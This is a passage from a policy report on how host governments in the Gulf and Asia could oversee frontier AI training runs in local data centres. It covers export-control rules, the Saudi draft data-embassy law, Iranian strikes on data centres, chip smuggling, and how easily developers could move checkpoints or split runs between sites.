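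BIS has since dealt with part of this criticism. The November 2026 rule on renting chips to Chinese companies also covers data centres in the Emirates, and the July rule had already established that the approved list doesn't override restrictions on particular uses and users. But neither rule restores the reporting and security conditions for G42's new chips, so Just Security is right that Washington gave up formal oversight.

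In practice, G42 has a strong reason to behave as if the conditions still applied, at least until April, because it needs BIS to extend its approval and BIS can take it off the list at any time. But that incentive depends on what the American government wants. G42 might keep reporting on Chinese customers because Washington wants those reports, but it has no similar reason to report on a model's abilities.

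The July rule left Saudi Arabia subject to licensing, so Humain still has security and reporting duties that G42 no longer has for new purchases. The United States therefore has firmer legal rights over Humain than over G42, even though Humain's safeguards are less developed and it appears to have no equivalent of G42's monitoring system. Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and other governments in the region to ask for the same treatment as the Emirates.

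Before the chip approvals, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of a cryptocurrency venture belonging to President Trump's family, a purchase that Democrats in Congress have questioned. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026) reports that Helberg rejected the suggestion that the purchase had influenced chip policy, and that no authority has found wrongdoing. A later administration might still want to reopen the new terms because of the purchase.

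### What an American G42 would mean for the host

G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority of the company to American investors, according to TNW's summary of a September 2026 Bloomberg report. Another option is to create a new company in the United States. G42 has made no final decision. The July rule doesn't define a "U.S. company". Microsoft and the American private-equity firm Silver Lake already own minority stakes in G42.

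Selling most of G42 to Americans would change who controls Stargate UAE's chips, even though the chips would stay where they are. The Emirates can currently influence the site as the government of the territory and through Sheikh Tahnoon's control of G42, which is quicker and needs no legislation. After a sale, G42's board would answer to its American owners, and American courts would probably have full authority over the company. The Emirati government would then need a law or contract to demand logs or pause a training run, and it has published neither.

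Emirati officials seem aware of the tension. At the March meeting they said they wanted to move closer to American technology and standards while preserving the country's "sovereign decision-making". They could protect some of that control by writing inspection rights into the terms of the sale while American buyers and officials want the deal to succeed.

The Emirati government has used its authority to protect G42 from American scrutiny. In 2024 its ambassador in Washington stopped US congressional committee staff from meeting G42 and Emirati officials, according to a congressional spokesperson quoted in The Hindu's *UAE blocks meetings between AI firm G42 and U.S. congressional staffers*.

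### The Saudi draft law on foreign data centres

A host government can also give up some authority to attract foreign customers. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let certain data centres in the kingdom operate under foreign law. The consultation closed that May, and the government does not appear to have enacted the law.

The idea comes from the data embassy, a data centre that one state keeps in another's territory with protections like those of a diplomatic mission. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement, to hold backup copies of its government databases. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. In 2018 Bahrain took the idea further towards commercial use with a law under which data that foreign customers store in Bahraini data centres is subject to the law of their home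 countries.

The Saudi draft has three types of hub. The last column of the table is inferred from how the draft divides authority, because the details would depend on agreements that Saudi Arabia has not yet made.

| Hub | Who uses it | Whose law applies | What Saudi officials could probably still check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government alone | The foreign government's | Power use and deliveries, from outside |
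| Extended | An approved operator and its customers | The foreign partner country's, as agreed with Saudi Arabia | The same, plus whatever the agreement allows |
| Virtual | Customers of a provider in Saudi Arabia | A designated foreign state's for customers' data, Saudi law for the rest | The building, the chips and perhaps the operator's logs |

This law would not be useful for the Nvidia–Humain sites, because Saudi officials have described them as a national asset. It would suit the AWS–Humain zone better. If AWS registered the zone as a virtual hub under American law, a developer's checkpoints would probably be treated as customer data. A Saudi inspector could count chips and ask who had rented them, but would need an American court's help to obtain a checkpoint. The court would have little basis to order the developer to hand one over, because American law does not require anyone to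 test a model in training.

An extended hub could leave a larger gap in oversight, because Saudi law would not apply inside it and the partner country's law might not cover training. A developer could then have the protection of a foreign legal system without a foreign regulator overseeing its training. Choosing an EU member as the partner would not necessarily help, because the AI Act's duties depend on whether a model is sold or used in the Union.

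### What a host can inspect after granting an embassy

The host country still controls what crosses the boundary of a private hub. Its utility supplies the electricity, its customs officers see the chips arrive, and its telecoms companies may carry the data. A power meter like the one Kimpson and colleagues simulated could sit on the utility's side of the fence. Saudi officials might be able to tell from its readings that someone was training a model, but not what the model could do.

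The host could also cut the power or end the agreement, but without access to the model it would have little information on which to base that decision. If it suspected a dangerous run, it would have to choose between trusting the foreign government's assurances and shutting down a run that might be harmless, such as one training a weather model.

There are reasonable arguments for accepting this. Immunity from local disclosure orders would ease developers' fear of losing their weights to the host. A country that offers it may attract sites that would otherwise go elsewhere. Foreign governments might also be better inspectors if they had evaluators and the host had none.

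The trade is bad for safety only if the host also gives up inspection. A bilateral agreement could keep the operator's data confidential and still require notice of any training run above 10^26 FLOP, a sealed power meter, and tests by an institute that both countries trust. Saudi Arabia could ask for these terms before granting the immunity, but would need the other government's consent to add them once foreign law governed the site.

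### Iranian attacks and the plan to spread the campus

Iran has no legal claim over any Gulf data centre, but it has taken several offline. Its attacks in March 2026 damaged two AWS sites in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's regional services were still disrupted in September. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again, according to Just Security.

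Stargate UAE is also a potential target. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing the site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus lies near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack.

The UAE has been changing its plans in response to Iranian attacks, six people told Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The original design put all 5,000 MW on one site of about 26 square kilometres. The first 1,000 MW will probably stay there with extra protection, while the rest goes to several locations around the country. Officials are considering interceptors, electronic jamming, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, facilities inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviews the project's details.

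The war has weakened the commercial case for building data centres in the Gulf. In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the Emirates ranked ahead of the United States before the war. A Just Security article, co-written by two of the people who published that model, adds to it a six-month delay, 10 per cent higher construction costs outside the computing equipment, and yearly war insurance equal to 0.5 per cent of the investment. With these changes, an Emirati site probably earns less than an American one.

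### What the redesign does to host leverage

Splitting the campus among several sites would not stop the Emirates from hosting a large training run. If G42 divided the remaining 4,000 MW equally among ten sites, each would have 400 MW, almost twice what Abilene was running at the end of 2025. But the developer would depend less on any single site. If the government paused one over a safety concern, the developer might have spare chips at another. The government could close all the sites, since they would be in the same country, but that would be far more drastic than pausing a run.

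Underground halls would also be harder for outsiders to monitor, because the site could hide much of the cooling equipment that analysts count in satellite images, or place it away from the computers. Foreign governments would then depend more on Emirati permits, power readings and permission to enter. That dependence might be the only way the redesign strengthens the host.

The host government's control over electricity also grows with the campus, but so does the amount it could lose. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). If the government had built power stations for the campus, it would lose its largest customers if the developers left, so it would be reluctant to risk a long dispute.

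The need for American military protection, however, discourages the Emirates from intervening in training runs. The country depends on the United States for chips, and American forces at Al Dhafra are part of its defence. If it ordered an American company to stop a training run against Washington's wishes, it would put both relationships at risk during a war. It could act much more safely if American officials shared its concern, but those officials could then give the developer the order themselves.

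The war has also shown that the Emirates have influence in Washington. TNW, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the fighting began, and the country received its new export status a few months later. The Emirates' military support gave American officials a reason to grant a request. As far as the public record shows, the Emirati government used that influence to get access to chips and asked for no role in overseeing the models trained on them.

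### What is running, and whether anyone plans to train there

Microsoft has the clearest record of operating AI chips in the Emirates. By November 2025 it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's A100 chips there and held licences for another 60,400, to be filled with GB300s. An A100 performs about 3.12 × 10^14 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. With the usual 40 per cent utilisation, the whole allowance could do:

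81,900 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10^19 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (1.0 × 10^19) ≈ 9.8 million seconds ≈ 113 days

A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore take nearly four months if Microsoft could combine all the chips in one cluster. It has instead spread them across several data centres and uses them for inference, giving customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others.

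Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them. G42 received its first batch by May 2026, but nobody has said how large it was. Stargate UAE was not yet running in November. The Emirati embassy promised 500 MW in 2026, well above the 200 MW that Epoch AI expected by December.

The first 200 MW would be enough for a frontier-scale training run. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 253,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days under the same assumptions. By early 2028, the full Stargate UAE could do the same in a day and a half.

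The public plans suggest that the campus will be used mainly for inference. The Commerce Department's announcement emphasises fast services for the nearly half of the world's population who live within 3,200 kilometres of the Emirates, and G42 describes the campus as a hub for "low-latency inferencing" in AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. Training does not need to be near users. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has described Stargate UAE as a way to connect Emirati agencies and companies to the most advanced models.

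AWS and Humain designed their Saudi zone partly for large-scale training, and Saudi officials want the Nvidia chips to train national models for government, industry and universities. The first 18,000 of those chips could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 64 days, but a national model may need far less computation and might not be among the most capable of its time. According to Just Security, Saudi officials had begun to emphasise using AI over training new models even before the war.

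No developer has publicly announced a frontier training run at any of the four sites. The risk of attack gives developers a further reason to train elsewhere, since a missile strike could halt a run partway through, whereas a company can redirect customers' queries to another data centre within minutes. OpenAI could still decide to train at Stargate UAE, because the machines there can both train models and answer queries. G42 might notice the change from its logs and power readings, but no published agreement specifies what it would have to report, or to whom.

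## Asian host countries and the limits placed on them

South-East Asian governments have less direct control over their data centres than Gulf rulers do, because private companies own most of the sites and foreign customers use much of the computing power. But they decide which sites get land, power and water, and Malaysia and Singapore have both acted against chip smuggling. No government in the region is publicly known to have asked a tenant what it was training. Since November 2026, an American licence rule that favours American companies has also affected who can bring advanced chips into the region.

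### Why the data centres came

Singapore was the region's first hub. It has many undersea cables and a large financial industry, but little land and almost no energy of its own. The government stopped approving new data centres in 2019, and by 2020 data centres were using about 7 per cent of the country's electricity. The government resumed approvals in 2022 but rationed them through a competition that rewarded energy efficiency and economic benefits. Four winners shared about 80 MW in 2023. In 2024 officials promised at least 300 MW more, and in December 2025 they opened a second competition, for at least 200 MW. The country's older data centres have a total capacity of more than 1,400 MW, but they are spread over some 70 sites and mostly do ordinary computing.

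Much of the demand that Singapore couldn't meet went across the strait to Johor, the southernmost state of mainland Malaysia. Johor offered cheap land, available grid power and cables to Singapore short enough that customers hardly notice the distance. It had about 10 MW of data-centre capacity in 2021, and by 2024 it had well over 1,000 MW running, under construction or planned. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that the same attractions, along with growing digital markets, brought American and Chinese technology companies to the wider region.

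By November 2026 Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were operating (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). The 117 projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*), more than the roughly 20,000 MW that all of peninsular Malaysia used at its peak in 2024. The average is 200 MW per project, about what Abilene used for 100,000 chips.

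Much of this capacity may never be used. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that operators reserve electricity long before they need it, to lock in the price, and that about half of the reserved capacity may be meant for Chinese clients. But the investment still matters to the government, since data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of all investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026.

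Indonesia and Thailand are smaller hosts, each with a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity in operation in 2025. Indonesia's sites are mainly around Jakarta and on Batam, an island close to Singapore. Thailand's are around Bangkok and in the industrial provinces to its east. Microsoft has promised to invest $1.7 billion in Indonesia, and TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance founded, has promised to invest $8.8 billion in Thailand. Most of the computing in both countries serves apps, shops and businesses in the region, so the investment totals are weak evidence of how much AI training takes place there.

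### Chinese developers on American chips

A Chinese developer could rent American chips in the region from a local company, which American export rules allowed until November 2026, or try to buy them through a foreign subsidiary.

The Wall Street Journal described a case of renting in June 2025. Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives that held training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there with advanced Nvidia chips, and the engineers planned to take the resulting model home. If each server held eight chips as fast as an H100, the usual assumptions give:

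300 × 8 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 9.5 × 10^17 operations per second

10^25 ÷ (9.5 × 10^17) ≈ 10.5 million seconds ≈ 122 days

A run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken more than three years, so this was a serious training project but well below the frontier. The newspaper also reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Jakarta. Those could perform 10^25 FLOP in about 50 days.

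Larger developers have used the region too. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres. A year later The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing. Both reports rely on journalists' sources and give no figures for the size of a training run. They make it likely that some leading Chinese models depend on foreign sites, but not that any single site could match Abilene.

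Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries needed a licence to buy advanced chips, but some sellers may not have realised this in the year before BIS clarified the requirement in May 2026. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that one source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that, by their estimate, hundreds of thousands of chips had gone to such subsidiaries in that time. Nvidia said the clarification changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already told it of the requirement by letter. The chips probably stayed in use, because BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they didn't have to stop using or servicing the ones they had.

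### Megaspeed and the parties to a Johor site

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, has attracted more official attention than any other supplier. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in other companies' data centres and installs its own servers and chips. Tan notes a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre belonging to YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. The building was therefore Malaysian, the operator's parent Singaporean, the customer Chinese and the chips American. Each of the four governments had some claim over the work, but it isn't publicly known whether any of them knew what Alibaba was doing with the machines.

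Speedmatrix also leased 18 MW from DayOne, a Singapore-based data-centre company, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). At 2 kilowatts per chip, that is enough for about 9,000 chips. The type of chip and its use are not public, but if the chips were as fast as the GB300, they could complete 10^25 FLOP in 13 days and 10^26 in a little over four months. A single tenant in one rented hall could therefore have passed the thresholds in European, Californian and Korean law. Malaysia has no threshold of its own.

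### The powers that Malaysia and Singapore have used

Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export advanced American AI chips or ship them through the country. The rule was still in force in November 2026, when the trade ministry was reviewing whether anyone had improperly re-exported chips from Malaysia, according to Tan's *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (2026). Importing the chips needs no permit. The rule was designed to catch smuggling. It doesn't cover rental, in which the chips stay in Johor and only data crosses the border, so the engineers with the suitcases would not have needed a permit in either direction.

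An import permit would be more useful for overseeing training. It could require the importer to state who will use the chips and for what, and to report any later change. Malaysia already treats false customs information about these goods as a serious offence, so it has a way to punish importers who lie.

The ministry also visits data centres, including the halls that Speedmatrix occupied. In November it denied that these visits had cleared the company of wrongdoing and called them routine monitoring of the industry. They are the closest the region comes to the site inspections discussed earlier. The ministry hasn't published what its officials look for, but the visits seem not to have settled even where the chips went. Two weeks after the denial, the government urged Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed, as Free Malaysia Today reported (*Govt urges Nvidia to be transparent about Megaspeed*,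 2026). Nvidia, an American company, may therefore know more about some machines in Johor than the Malaysian government does.

In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would receive servers worth about $390 million. The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia, and ministers said they might contain Nvidia chips. Prosecutors used fraud charges because Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls as such. In November 2026 Singapore and the United States were also both investigating Megaspeed over the alleged diversion of chips to China.

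Fraud law applies only if someone lied. If a company truthfully tells its supplier that it will rent chips to a developer in Hangzhou, a Singaporean prosecutor has no fraud case, however dangerous the developer's model is.

Limits on new sites have come mainly from shortages of power and water. In the Malaysian state of Johor, a screening committee had turned down about 30 per cent of applications by late 2024. A year later, a state official said Johor would stop approving two classes of data centre that use especially large amounts of water for cooling. Malaysia still approved 86 data-centre and cloud projects in the first nine months of 2026. Limits on water use may even suit AI developers, since modern chip racks often use closed liquid loops that need little fresh water.

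| Measure | What it controls | What officials could learn about a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's export permit | Chips leaving or crossing the country | Nothing while the chips stay in place |
| Malaysia's visits to data centres | Not published | Who occupies a hall, and perhaps who the customers are |
| Singapore's fraud charges | False statements to suppliers | The real buyer, after the sale |
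| Singapore's capacity competitions | The number and efficiency of new sites | The planned size and use, years ahead |
| Johor's limits on new sites | Water use | The planned size |

As far as the public record shows, neither government has used any of these measures to find out about a training run or restrain one. Singapore's competitions would be the easiest to use this way, because a government with 200 MW to give out and far more applicants than it can satisfy can ask for almost anything, including notice of large runs. But a country that rations capacity so tightly is unlikely to host many frontier runs.

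### How quickly a tenant can lose its site

In November 2026 Malaysia showed that it can act quickly against a company's computing power when it has a reason to. After the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies to its export blacklist, the Entity List, Malaysia's trade ministry said on 24 November that the country's investment agency would advise every data-centre operator not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services. Malaysiakini, citing Bloomberg, reports that DayOne began contacting its lenders the same day and was moving to end the Speedmatrix lease.

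Any training under way in that hall would presumably have to stop too. Malaysia's notice was only advice and needed no new law. DayOne had its own reasons to follow it, because it depends on its lenders and hopes to sell shares in the United States. A host could in principle send a similar notice about a developer that refused to let anyone test a dangerous model. But without American sanctions behind the notice, operators might weigh the advice against the rent they would lose by following it.

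The American list also had a mistaken, or at least confusing, entry. It placed three of the companies under Malaysia, but the ministry replied that one of them, PT Megaspeed International, was neither a Malaysian entity nor a tenant in the country. According to Tan, it is an Indonesian subsidiary. Local officials could check this in their own records, but a government supervising from abroad often lacks that kind of knowledge.

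### A licence for five countries

Besides limiting what Chinese companies can rent, the November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company is involved. BIS's stated reason is a higher-than-normal risk that someone will divert the chips. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security staff.

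American companies are largely exempt. A seller needs no licence if the chips are for a company headquartered in the United States, or for a subsidiary whose ultimate parent is, but it must report the transaction, as Morrison Foerster explains. The licence requirement also covers transfers within the five countries, so a Malaysian company that buys used chips from an American company nearby may need a licence even though the chips were exempt when they arrived.

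Suppose Google and YTL each order the same racks for sites in Johor. Google's supplier only has to file a report and ship them, but YTL's supplier has to apply for a licence, and BIS may take months, attach conditions or refuse. In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a three-month delay costs a 100 MW American site $178 million. A Malaysian site would have different costs, but the figure gives some idea of what a licensing delay could cost YTL.

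Lenders reacted before the rule came out. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). After the rule came out, the former project manager who spoke to Mustaffa thought that up to half of the capacity already under contract in South-East Asia might never appear. Others in the industry expected less damage to data centres that serve social media and online shops, some of which should benefit from the exemption for recommender systems.

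The Malaysian government largely accepted the rule. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should comply, as AsiaOne reported in *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked the US government to clarify the requirements and planned to notify all 117 approved projects once it had done so, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026).

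On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. It would not accept similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere that make chips there for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). He also voiced concern about the restrictions on data centres, but his refusal covered only chip manufacturing. Malaysia's chip factories give it bargaining power that most host countries lack, and he was using it to protect investment.

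Singapore's Prime Minister Lawrence Wong disputed part of the American case, calling claims that the country had excess computing capacity "misguided and wrong", according to a headline in The Straits Times.

### More American operators, fewer licence conditions

If the exemption works as its terms suggest, American companies will own a growing share of the region's advanced chips. Google alone has a $15 billion project in Malaysia. That shift in ownership would change which government is best able to oversee a training run in the region.

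When a Malaysian company runs a site, the United States can attach conditions to the chip licence, such as customer screening or a right to visit, but it has little other authority over the company. A site that Google runs needs no licence, so the United States cannot impose conditions that way. However, Google must obey American courts and would have to obey any law on training that Congress passed. If Google replaced the Malaysian company as operator, the United States would gain legal authority over the operator but lose an existing way to ask for reports and inspections abroad.

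This is awkward for model safety, because a frontier run in Johor is most likely to take place at a large site with an American operator and an American developer, the very case in which BIS has given up its chance to set terms in advance. BIS will learn from the seller's report that the chips arrived, but the report doesn't have to cover what anyone trains on them. Neither Malaysian law nor US federal law fills this gap, although a large Californian developer would still have to report to California.

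Malaysia still has authority over its territory, so its officials could visit Google's data halls as they visited Speedmatrix's, but its bargaining position is getting weaker. When Chinese and American companies competed for Johor's electricity, Malaysia could risk losing a customer that rejected its terms. With much of the Chinese demand gone and local firms waiting for licences, it has fewer other buyers for the power.

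Washington adds to the pressure by threatening countries that tolerate evasion. Besides trade measures, it could lower a country's standing in the American export system or put companies there on the Entity List. A South-East Asian government that wanted to scrutinise an American developer's training run would still depend on American goodwill for its chips and much of its trade.

### India, Japan and South Korea

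India, Japan and South Korea are not among the five countries, and their home markets are much larger than Malaysia's or Singapore's. India has more than 1.4 billion people and is one of the biggest chatbot markets by number of users. Google plans to spend $15 billion on a gigawatt-scale site in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. Japan and South Korea have fewer people, but their customers are rich and a foreign developer would not want to lose them.

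Japan set up an AI safety institute in February 2024, and South Korea followed that November. Both institutes can draw on researchers from state technical bodies, so they could help interpret an operator's logs or test a checkpoint, if a developer provided one. India announced an institute in January 2025 that works mainly through universities and other partners. Malaysia's trade officials have no comparable team to help them.

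A large market and a technical institute together give a government more say over a finished model, but they help much less before release. The Japanese and South Korean institutes were set up to do research and testing, and neither has a known right to enter a data centre or demand an unfinished model. South Korea's AI law adds binding safety duties, but they apply to a foreign developer only if it has a connection to the Korean market. A company that trained a model in Ulsan for internal use in California would probably have no such duties.

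South Korea may gain more from having its own developers. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the government and to Korean companies such as Samsung and Naver. If one company put 50,000 GB300 chips in a single cluster, it could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days. South Korea would then be both host and home state, with authority over the company's managers and engineers as well as its buildings. It would still depend on American chips, as nearly every other country does.

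### China at home and abroad

China has more control over its data centres than any other host in Asia. The country holds at least 10 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, its own companies run nearly all of it, and they would find it hard to refuse instructions from officials. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips in new projects and to remove foreign chips from early-stage projects. A government that can choose a data centre's hardware could presumably also find out what was running on it.

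It is harder to tell whether China uses this power for safety. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that companies offer to the public in mainland China and exempt models still in development. European law has a similar exemption, though Chinese officials are less likely to feel bound by theirs.

When a Chinese developer trains a model in Johor, China is still the developer's home state, though it no longer hosts the training. It can question the managers in Hangzhou, forbid the project or demand the finished weights. In October 2026 it proposed a more formal power over what its companies take abroad. The draft export controls cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

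The draft would control the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A developer could therefore serve customers in Bangkok from a data centre in Shanghai without a licence, but would need one to copy a restricted model's weights to a data centre in Bangkok. Technology already published in papers or open-source releases would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

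The draft could affect training as well as deployment. A developer that wanted to train in Malaysia would have to send its code there, and perhaps an earlier model to build on. If either counted as a listed technology, Beijing would learn of the project before it began. It is less clear whether the draft would cover weights that the developer computed in Johor and never brought to China. Weights that an American company computes in Abu Dhabi raise a similar question.

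The American and Chinese rules could also work against each other. If the November rule leads Chinese developers to train at home and use foreign sites only for inference, as SemiAnalysis expects, they would need a Chinese licence to run a restricted model at those sites. The two governments could decide between them whether a Chinese model is trained in Johor and whether it may run there afterwards. Malaysia supplies the land, water and electricity but would have no formal part in either decision.

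## Whether a developer could move a run to another country

A host government can attach conditions to a training run, but a developer that can leave easily has little reason to accept them. Copying an unfinished model to another country can take less than an hour. Finding enough unused chips to continue training it is much harder, and most of the sites big enough are in the United States.

### Moving the checkpoint

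A developer needs more than the weights to resume a run exactly where it stopped. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) counts 16 bytes of training state for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model): 2 for the weight, 2 for the latest correction to it, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for the running averages that the software uses to size the next correction.

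Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has 2 trillion parameters. It was the largest model whose training details were known to the research group behind Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* For a model of that size, over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second:

2 × 10^12 parameters × 16 bytes = 32 terabytes

32 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^11 bits per second ≈ 2,560 seconds ≈ 43 minutes

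The other things a developer might want to move also travel quickly. The table uses an assumed size of 4 bytes per token (a fragment of text).

| What moves | Size | Time at 100 gigabits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone, 2 trillion parameters | 4 terabytes | 5 minutes |
| Full training state, 2 trillion parameters | 32 terabytes | 43 minutes |
| Training data, 30 trillion tokens | 120 terabytes | 2 hours 40 minutes |
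| Full training state, 72 trillion parameters | 1,152 terabytes | 26 hours |

The last row is for a hypothetical model, 36 times larger than Behemoth, that Epoch AI used to test the limits of the technology. Even that model would take only about a day to move. The weights of a 2-trillion-parameter model would fit on a portable drive.

A developer could send a checkpoint abroad every hour during the run, before any dispute arose, and the host would then have nothing left to withhold. To prevent this, the host would have to forbid it in the original agreement and monitor the site's data lines from the first day.

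Restarting from a checkpoint is also routine, because large clusters break down often. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's training runs in Ohio were interrupted once for every 47,000 hours of chip time. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, that would mean an interruption about every 28 minutes. Restarting at a new site takes more work, because engineers have to divide the model among a different number of chips and find the faulty ones, but a developer with compatible hardware waiting could probably be training again within days.

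### Finding the chips

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which uses Epoch AI's data, listed 76 large AI sites in operation and 20 under construction on 18 November 2026. Epoch AI generally includes a site only if it will reach about 100 MW when complete. That much power is enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month, so dozens of sites could probably host a run of that size if their owners cleared the machines of other work.

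Far fewer could take a run that used the whole of a leading site. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the three largest in November were:

- New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at 1,037 MW;
- Colossus 2, on the edge of Memphis, which belongs to SpaceX, at 946 MW;
- Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, at 824 MW.

All three are in the United States, as are most of the sites that Epoch AI tracks. In June 2026 Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe together had less computing power than New Carlisle. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no large concentrations of AI chips publicly known to be operating.

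These figures are for total capacity, and nobody publishes a count of idle chips. Owners have little reason to leave hundreds of megawatts of capacity unused when they can rent it out. A developer forced out of one site would therefore have to take chips from its own customers and researchers or rent them from another company. At $10 an hour per chip, the rate that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume, a developer that cleared 100,000 of its own chips for the run would forgo up to $24 million a day.

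Competitors sometimes rent data centres to each other. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI business as the owner of the original Colossus site and Anthropic as its user. But the chips also have to suit the developer's software. Code written for Nvidia's chips needs substantial work before it runs well on Google's, so moving to a site with different chips could delay a run by weeks.

Building a replacement would take far too long to save a run. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in just under two years, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI got the first 147 MW at Abilene running in thirteen months, while the American company Colt took six years to open a 100 MW site in Mumbai after buying the land. Meanwhile, the computing capacity of the world's largest site has been doubling every seven months. If that continued for the 24 months of a typical American project:

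2^(24 ÷ 7) ≈ 11

The record site would be about eleven times larger by the time the replacement opened.

Whether a developer can move a run therefore depends mainly on where the run starts. When the first 200 MW at Stargate UAE opens, OpenAI will already have four times that capacity at Abilene, and it plans 1,750 MW in New Mexico by 2028. It could move a run from Abu Dhabi to the United States if it were willing to interrupt other work. A developer using all of New Carlisle has no foreign site to move to. Threats to leave are most believable against small hosts, which also have the least bargaining power.

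Even so, a host government can enforce small demands. If restarting elsewhere would take a week and disrupt paying customers, a developer gains nothing by leaving to avoid a three-day pause. It might well leave if the government demanded a copy of the weights.

### How training across several sites works

A developer could also avoid depending on one host by splitting a run between sites from the start. In the simplest method, each site holds a full copy of the model and processes different data. After each step, the sites exchange their proposed corrections, average them and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical.

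Distance and bandwidth both limit splitting a run between countries. Light in a fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a 15,000-kilometre cable, roughly enough to link the eastern United States with the Gulf, adds 75 milliseconds each way. Bandwidth is the bigger problem, because each site has to send about as many numbers as the model has parameters at every step.

Epoch AI worked through an extreme case. It imagined 23 data centres beside American gas power stations with spare capacity, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre and drawing 10,000 MW between them. They would train the 72-trillion-parameter model in about 100 days, with each step taking just under five seconds. To lose no more than 5 per cent of that time, the sites would have to finish each exchange within about a quarter of a second. With 16 bits per number and a connection of 6 petabits a second:

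72 × 10^12 × 16 ÷ (6 × 10^15) ≈ 0.19 seconds

Adding the delay along the fibre brings this to about 0.22 seconds. A link of that capacity would carry 30 times as much as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI nevertheless estimated that the whole network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. Running it under an ocean would be much more expensive.

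Researchers at Google have cut the need for bandwidth by having the sites communicate less often. In their method, called DiLoCo, each site trains alone for many steps and then shares only the total change. The newest version, which Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe, divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one per step. A central program merges whatever has arrived and doesn't wait for slow sites. For a 2-trillion-parameter model with five-second steps and 16 bits per number, each site would send about:

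2 × 10^12 × 16 ÷ 24 ÷ 5 ≈ 270 gigabits a second

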